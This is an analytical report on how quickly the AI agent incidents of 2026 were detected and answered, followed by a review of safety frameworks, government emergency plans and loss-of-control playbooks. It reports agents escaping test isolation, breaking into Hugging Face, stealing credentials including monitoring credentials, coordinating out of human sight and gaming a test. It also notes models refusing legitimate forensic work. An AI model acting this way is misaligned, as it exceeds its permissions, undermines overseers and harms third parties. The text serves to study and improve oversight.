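Danzig's advice has drawbacks. Adaptable equipment is often worse at any one job than equipment designed for it, and spare capacity looks like waste in every year without an emergency. Buying several competing designs means buying some that turn out to be useless. If the forecast is right, a specialised plan will usually be cheaper and work better. The hospital beside the river should buy flood doors, because the river will rise again. Paying more for adaptability makes the most sense where past forecasts have been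 poor and a wrong one would be hard to correct in time.

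## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and answered

Anyone who writes an emergency plan for AI needs to estimate how soon people will notice a problem and how soon they can stop it. The incidents of 2026 provide some figures. Most involved *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, and most happened while companies were testing or training the systems. They did far less harm than an AI crisis would, but responders faced the same kinds of delay. *Detection lag* is the time from an event until someone notices it, and *response lag* is the time from then until someone takes effective action.

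### The incidents and their dates

The best-documented case began in tests run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which describes them in a technical report of August 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

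| Incident | Began | Who noticed | Action | Outsiders learned | Detection lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from the victim's side | 11 July | Hugging Face, about 11 July | Attack ended 13 July | 16 July | Under a day | 2 days |
| The same break-in, from OpenAI's side | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Tests had stopped on 19 July | 21 July | 9 days | None |
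| OpenAI agents on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | Australian government learned of it | 10 September | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Up to 4 months | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Spring | OpenAI, before September | Unclear | 4 September | Unclear | Unclear |
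| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes | Run stopped | By 25 September | Minutes | 2 hours |
| Gemini agents probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI, during the probing | Unclear | By 16 November | Short | Unclear |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The two lags for the Medicare episode are ranges because OpenAI learned of the episode at some point in August, but they add up to 84 days.

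*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the disclosure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Anadolu Agency wrote in July that the earliest breach dated to April. The timing of the September training run comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations.

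The October case has the weakest source, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian web article that relies on a press report of 16 November. According to the article, Google made the model, but Trajectory Labs, a research company, ran the test. The company gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and they began probing the website of Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress. Epoch AI's staff noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to them, but couldn't independently confirm which model the agents used.

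Outsiders noticed many of the incidents. Hugging Face and Epoch AI were the targets, and independent researchers exposed the wiki episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had reported them.

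In late November, reports began to cover products already in use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* relays a claim by NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, that xAI's Grok Bot made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on its employees' accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own.

### What the table leaves out

These cases are few and not a random sample. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. The 80 were not necessarily all successful attacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, which could include anything from a break-in to a blocked request.

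The cases aren't independent either. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one outside company had a part in tests at all three developers. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that some of the models found a route to the internet because of a misconfigured test. Several breaches at different developers may therefore reflect one contractor's mistakes.

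Most of the dates come from the developers. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the July break-in, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their review covered only 7 to 13 July. It therefore left out how OpenAI handled the earlier alerts and responded on 19 July.

The table omits incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten incidents happen on the first day of each month from April to September, and staff notice half of them the same day and the other half six months later. On 1 October they know of 35 incidents, and only five of those took six months to notice, although the same will be true of half of all 60. There is also a bias that makes detection look slower, because journalists have little reason to report an agent that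 staff stopped within a minute. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the lags in the table are more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as averages.

### Where the time went

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's chronology begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to a software service they shared. The first staff sighting it reports was about 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI began to stop the tests 54 days later.

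| Period | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | One team had seen the behaviour, and it continued |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Staff followed a security alert to the agents, then advised that the tests need not stop |
| 5 to 8 July | 3 days | Staff found that agents had taken over a shared software service, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 8 to 19 July | 11 days | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
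| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 UTC | 5½ hours | Staff investigated a new alert and began to stop the tests |

Halving the last period would have saved less than three hours out of 54 days. Those hours mattered, because the agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets less than three hours after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. But most of the delay came earlier and had little to do with how fast anyone worked.

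On 27 June and 5 July people read the alerts and acted on what they understood. After the second alert, staff took the service offline the same day and had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours of opening the incident. They also reported the software's flaw to its manufacturer. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or grasp what the agents' communication meant. So staff repaired the software and gave the same kind of work to the same models. The hospital ward that became very good at treating influenza made a similar mistake with its new illness. OpenAI had trained some of these models during the weeks when agents were leaving one another messages. An agent was back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild.

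From 8 to 19 July the main problem was missing monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated on checking the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and focused less on research runs like these. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a different kind of incident.

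Misattribution caused further delay. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI dates this to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and staff made the connection only when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. Its own investigation was also slowed because the leading AI models it asked to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events refused part of the work on safety grounds, according to The Record.

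If California's account is right, OpenAI detected the agent within minutes on 20 September, but no system was authorized to stop the run automatically, so it continued for two more hours until people intervened. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had announced a stricter rule under which its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 that the alarm is false. That rule should have ended the run within about an hour. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

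The Medicare case shows another delay, between a company learning of an incident and anyone else learning of it. The Australian government could not look for damage until it heard of the episode, so for the government all 84 days were detection lag. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode because, it said later, the activity did not amount to a security incident. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of models behaving in unintended ways. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI had known of these cases for 114, 69 and 38 days when it published the reports.

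OpenAI's framework sets a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no deadline, although outsiders most need to hear about these. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also been slow, reporting similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

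### The pauses

Stopping one test is a much smaller decision than stopping a company's training. OpenAI said it had shut down all work with the July model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped training and using the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running, which suggests that a company may need days to find every copy of a model it has decided to stop.

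In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This stage of training uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that it wanted time to work on safeguards and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It started that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

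OpenAI went further after the training incident of 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported by 27 September that the company had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The two reports imply different response times, days in the first and weeks or months in the second.

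The August pause and the new safeguards didn't prevent another escape in September. But OpenAI took nine days to discover what its agents had done in July and, by California's account, only minutes in September. Better monitoring may explain the change, although the two incidents differed and two cases are too few to be sure. Pauses also gave staff time to learn from failures. After several incidents with an earlier long-running model, OpenAI stopped using it internally and turned the incidents into tests. OpenAI found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use.

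### Whether anyone knew what the models could do

OpenAI ran the July tests to measure how well its models could hack, and turned off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The incident came out of an attempt to improve what Boyd called orientation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so size alone would not have warned anyone.

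METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known general measure of their ability. It gives a model many software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do each one, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. METR's January 2026 table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

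METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in January, then in March corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates are closer to four months, including one of 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute published in May for the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, a judgement based on a test m months ago is too low by a factor of

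2^(m/4)

The length of the tasks that AI models can handle grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months and 8 in a year. Someone who sets safeguards using last year's results is therefore preparing for a model that can handle tasks only an eighth as long as current models can.

METR estimated that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are that long. If a set contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would change the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. If a model passed nearly all of them, its success rate would not fall to 50 per cent at any task length in the data. For the strongest models, the measure therefore gives a minimum but no reliable estimate.

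Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would have left out much of what mattered in July. It measures how long a software task one model can complete, but hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack. It also doesn't measure whether a model will do something its developers have forbidden.

### A scale of warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, has tried to track behaviour more directly. In February, its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. It defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does outside its authorised bounds, and lists seven indicators that this state may be approaching.

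- Scheming: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception: systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preservation: resisting shutdown or correction, which includes expanding capabilities without permission.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or data beyond what the system may have.
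- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation.
- Drift: gradually losing good behaviour over successive versions or uses.

They then set out five warning levels above a level 0 for normal operation. The table applies them to the July break-in.

| Level | Condition | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | Fits, since the agents were under test |
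| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator | Fits the second half |
| 3 | Several incidents in deployed systems with a consistent pattern | Does not fit, since OpenAI had not deployed the agents |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm | Fits on indicators and harm |
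| 5 | Failure of basic controls, corrections that do not work, harm on a large scale | Does not fit, since both companies regained control |

The agents took credentials they had no right to use, which is unauthorised resource acquisition, and coordinated outside human control, which counts as manipulation. They also looked for the answers to the test instead of solving it, arguably a case of goal misgeneralisation. That makes three indicators, and Hugging Face suffered measurable harm. But in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse what is happening. In this case they could, which points to level 3 or below. The same incident is therefore level 1 by where the agents were running, at most level 3 by whether people could recover, and level 4 by indicators and harm, so two officials using the scale in good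 faith could disagree by three levels.

Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues leave specific countermeasures to later publications, so the levels do not yet trigger a set response, as the river gauge does at four metres. The levels also depend heavily on whether a system is in use or under test, and the July agents did their damage while under test. OpenAI's team saw its agents exchanging messages in late May. Taken alone, that episode would have been at level 1, and it would still have been there on 10 July, the day before the break-in.

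## Plans written in advance for an AI crisis

Officials who use the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels learn how worried to be, but still have to work out what to do. A full plan sets out the response in advance, including who gives the order and whether anyone can refuse it. By 2026, AI companies, governments and research institutes had all written such plans. The companies began using theirs that year, so we can compare their promises with their actions.

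### Triggers that developers set for themselves

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published rules for which safeguards a model must have, depending on what it can do. The developer tests each new model for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add protections before going further. The riverside hospital used its gauge in the same way, except that an AI developer both runs the tests and sets the thresholds.

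OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

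OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a general goal.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had a similar structure but contained a firmer promise, that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4. Although it had not confirmed that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, it could not rule this out.

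Some governments now require these frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though they choose their own thresholds. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. The European Union has a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with its AI Act. Developers who follow the code report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. They also define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when one will.

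### What governments have prepared

A framework may tell a company when to add safeguards, but a government also needs to know when to treat an incident as an emergency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to write plans for specific AI scenarios, agree on the triggers that would activate them, and hold regular drills. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear, agreed thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They also found that companies' frameworks differed on how to escalate a growing problem to people with more authority.

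Somani and colleagues attribute part of this gap to problems with detection. Developers and governments don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs would give warning of one. Most detection relies on the developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Their nonbinding recommendations are a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that companies practise regularly, and fast, flexible ways to contain a system. They also want governments to consider compulsory incident reporting.

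China has gone further in bringing AI into its ordinary emergency system. According to Zhang and colleagues, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a response guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide has ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and it covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, the same four phases Chinese officials use for floods and epidemics. Companies that follow it automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

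The guide is a recommendation, and it mainly covers harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues want China to add compulsory safety frameworks aimed at catastrophes. They compare these frameworks to building codes that prevent fires, and say they are less interested in fire escapes. But a country needs both prevention and emergency response, because a developer's thresholds offer little guidance once a model is out.

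International plans are less developed. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that governments escalate some events immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control. The July break-in at Hugging Face would arguably have met the last condition, without anyone having to measure what the model could do. But if California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is right, governments that held an emergency call for each one would soon stop taking part. The condition needs to exclude small incidents, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

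Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising everything would take too long in an AI crisis and that international bodies should keep draft agreements ready for particular situations. It concedes that governments would still need the political will to use them.

### Regaining control of a system

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) addresses loss of control, the point where most frameworks stop. He defines it narrowly as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so he recommends preparing beforehand to make it merely costly. He divides the costly cases by cause. In adversarial cases, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In accidental cases, no person or system intends the outcome, as when many trading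 agents react to one another faster than people can follow.

| Class | Adversarial: planned escalation | Accidental: circuit-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national limits on networks and computing power |
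| 2 | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across many countries at once |

Circuit-breakers act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too far. They suit accidents because breaking the connection stops the process. But an adversary may adapt to each measure, so Gruetzemacher wants people with proper authority to choose each step. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring anything, because a hidden copy of the system could otherwise start again when the power came back.

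The distinction is useful, but someone has to make it during the crisis. The agents in the July break-in got round the controls meant to isolate them, which looks adversarial, yet they seem mainly to have been trying to get a better result on a test. By Gruetzemacher's definition the break-in was not a loss of control at all, since both companies recovered at moderate cost. He also leaves detection out of his framework and claims that the response should work even when detection works badly. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. This seems more convincing, because even an automatic switch needs a signal to set it off.

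Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines loss of control more broadly. Apollo, a British organisation that tests AI models, reviewed 130 works and sorted the scenarios in them by how severe and persistent the harm would be. It calls the mildest kind deviation, which causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national event. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. Strict loss of control means human extinction. The events of July were a deviation on this scale.

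Apollo thinks the science of measuring models' abilities is too immature to support rules by itself. It recommends that organisations control three things they can check today: where they use a system, which tools it can reach, and what it may do with them. For example, a company might let an agent that answers customers' emails read the order database but not change it or browse the web. The company can make that decision without knowing how capable the agent is. Apollo expects commercial pressure to weaken these limits, so it also wants emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

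In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025), Josh Clymer, then at Redwood Research, wrote a plan for a single company, an imaginary developer called Magma that takes the dangers seriously. He suggests that Magma should keep building more capable models until AI meaningfully speeds up its own research, and use the time before then mainly to prepare. Later it should put its effort into safety, aiming either to hand research over to AI systems it has good reason to trust or to help bring about a long pause that other developers join.

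Clymer quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". Eisenhower was speaking in 1957 to people preparing for a national emergency, and he reasoned that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way anyone planned. Clymer accordingly offers priorities and leaves the sequence of actions open. Events are therefore unlikely to make his advice obsolete, but it is hard to enforce, because the priorities change only if Magma's managers notice in time how much AI is doing.

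### A government exercise

RAND has tried to find out what officials would want in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a "Day After AGI" exercise, held over two months from the spring of 2025. AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the heads of departments who advise the president on national security.

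In the first half, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators find that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide, have begun to take over factories, and do not communicate.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to move forces to forestall Chinese action near Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They saw that the country could hardly do both, so they wanted to know who had attacked before choosing. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that the attackers might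 have compromised.

The players in the four runs had three priorities. They wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system and a cyberattack quickly, probably with help from AI companies. They wanted infrastructure that could survive, with backup systems and secure communications. They also wanted a detailed response plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down. Such a plan depends on many capabilities besides the first two. In every run the players doubted that the government could shut down selected machines at all. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and they would have needed cooperation from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. A plan written that week would have promised a response the government might not have been able to deliver, like Alyeska's promise to reach an oil spill in five hours.

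The exercise is better evidence of what officials lack than of what would help them. People who have just spent two hours without a plan naturally say they want one. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players ready-made plans to criticise, which would be a fairer test. Attribution, at least, was a real problem in July 2026, when OpenAI at first failed to recognise its own agents.

### What happened to the triggers in 2026

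Anthropic changed its rules first, on 24 February, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the most advanced work to less careful ones. But leading developers are seldom far ahead of one another, so a pause that requires a clear lead may never happen.

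The July break-in didn't trigger any of the capability levels in OpenAI's framework. A model at High needed safeguards before release, and only one at Critical needed them during development. The agents were still being tested. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

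A different model, Astra, set off the Critical trigger. Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI concluded on 6 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI did | Did the capability levels require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Agents had attacked Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks | No |
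| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Yes |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judged its safeguards good enough for release | Yes, by its own judgement |
| 3 September | Launch of Astra | Released it, with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities | Release allowed |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | No |
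| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber is Critical | Released it to a few vetted customers | Release allowed |

OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). So a rule written in advance changed what the company did within a day, on suspicion alone. The delay was short, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning.

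OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the case for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results and stood to gain from the release. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI worries a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

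OpenAI was changing its rules over the same weeks. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would extend its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now required monitoring whenever models as capable as Sol used tools in training or testing. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that staff should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and regulators expect one in industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the rules.

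In late October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages. Anthropic had begun similar restrictions two weeks earlier. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI was still rating new models by the old levels that month, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

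The safety review uses a safety case, so work stops unless staff can show that it is safe, whereas under the capability levels work continued unless a test showed danger. The July model got through because nobody had looked closely, which would have been a reason to wait under the newer rule.

### Out of date or not binding

One explanation for these failures is that plans written for weaker models become outdated within months. OpenAI published its first framework well before its models came near these abilities. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it grew about sixteenfold between the framework's April 2025 revision and August 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out Critical.

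The definition of Critical still worked in August, when OpenAI's staff could compare Astra with it and reach a conclusion. But ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, was no longer useful. Astra scored 100 per cent on it, and OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so the company had to build a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A threshold that describes an ability in ordinary words seems to stay useful longer than one based on a test score. The assumption that a model below Critical is safe to develop without special precautions no longer held either.

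The other explanation is that the plans fail because companies don't have to keep them. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's leaders are free to reject their own advisers' recommendations. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to enact safety and security requirements. Acting alone is also burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had already questioned whether it would be worth the trouble for one company to cut its data centres off from the internet by itself.

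Whether a company adds or removes precautions when it rewrites its plan helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the plan is out of date, the company would probably add precautions as models improve. If nobody is bound by the plan, the company would probably remove whatever has become burdensome. OpenAI added burdensome monitoring and stopped training twice when its capability levels did not require it, which fits the first explanation. But it was also facing lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, so it may not keep taking such precautions once the attention fades. Anthropic removed the most burdensome promise in its policy, which fits the second explanation, though it later cut its models' internet access without any such promise.

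Making the old rules binding would not have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so the agents would still have been running unmonitored even if a court had enforced it. Expiry explains that failure better than the lack of binding force does. Binding force would matter more in a crisis that required one company to stop for months while its competitors continued. Nothing in 2026 tested that, as the longest halt to OpenAI's most advanced training lasted weeks.

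Some parts of the plans worked well. The rule that a company should act when it cannot rule out a danger worked for Anthropic in 2025 and for OpenAI in August 2026. It let them act weeks sooner than if they had waited for proof, and a false alarm would only have delayed some work.

Apollo published advice to limit what a system can reach, whatever its abilities, and eleven months later, in October 2026, OpenAI adopted something close to this after two escapes. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers also look sound at the smallest scale, since an automatic switch might have ended the September training run about two hours sooner. OpenAI has since built a control room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The practised escalation procedures that RAND asked for would have addressed the problem in May and June, when for weeks one OpenAI team had seen its agents communicating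 but the company's leaders had not grasped it. Nobody has tried the shutdowns of networks and power supplies in the higher classes of Gruetzemacher's table, and the players in RAND's exercise doubted that the government could carry them out.

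## Building the capacity to respond to an AI crisis

The players in RAND's exercise wanted a detailed plan for shutting down compromised machines, but they doubted that the government could carry one out. Some writers on AI policy want governments and companies to first build *response capacity*, meaning people, tools, authority and reserves that they can use on whatever problem appears. Detailed decisions could then wait until the problem is known.

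The idea is older than the incidents of 2026. By 2021, people working on AI safety were asking how to prepare for *crunch time*, the last months or few years before AI transforms research and the economy. They supposed that most of the important safety work would happen then, so the most useful preparation might be to equip the people who would do it. They discussed learning the necessary subjects early, getting access to the most advanced systems, and holding drills in which a team pretends for a week that a breakthrough has just happened. They also noted that if nobody had agreed who would declare crunch time, people might spend much of it arguing about whether it had begun.

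### Keeping a government's options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, apply similar reasoning to governments in *Radical Optionality*. They assume that AI may cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that a technology with serious military uses will need some government oversight. They also assume that institutions capable of this oversight take years to build, because officials have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on being able to write and enforce good ones later.

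They would have AI companies report test results and security measures to a government office, and protect employees who warn that office of a danger even when nobody has broken the law. They would fund more government testing of models and write security standards to make theft harder. They also want a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They support if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs, so they accept that some decisions are worth making early.

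Winter and Bullock's main worry about early rules is that they go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it isn't directly comparable to the bill's threshold, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered the model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models the rules cover and revise the definition as models change.

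They argue that a 5 per cent chance of improving so large a transition would justify a measure's cost, even if it otherwise achieved nothing. This reasoning supports almost any measure that might help, so it gives an official no basis for deciding whether to hire analysts or pay for more testing first. The shortage of experts may be a tighter limit than money, because few people understand these systems well. When one agency hires an expert, another agency or an AI company's safety team loses one.

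Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They accept that the worst scenarios would require the executive to act quickly and decisively, but they fear that a government would abuse the power to do so. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Their fear is reasonable, but leaving out these powers means the government would understand a crisis well and have no new power to stop it. A narrow power, such as the power to halt one named system for three days unless a court extends the order, might avoid much of the danger of abuse.

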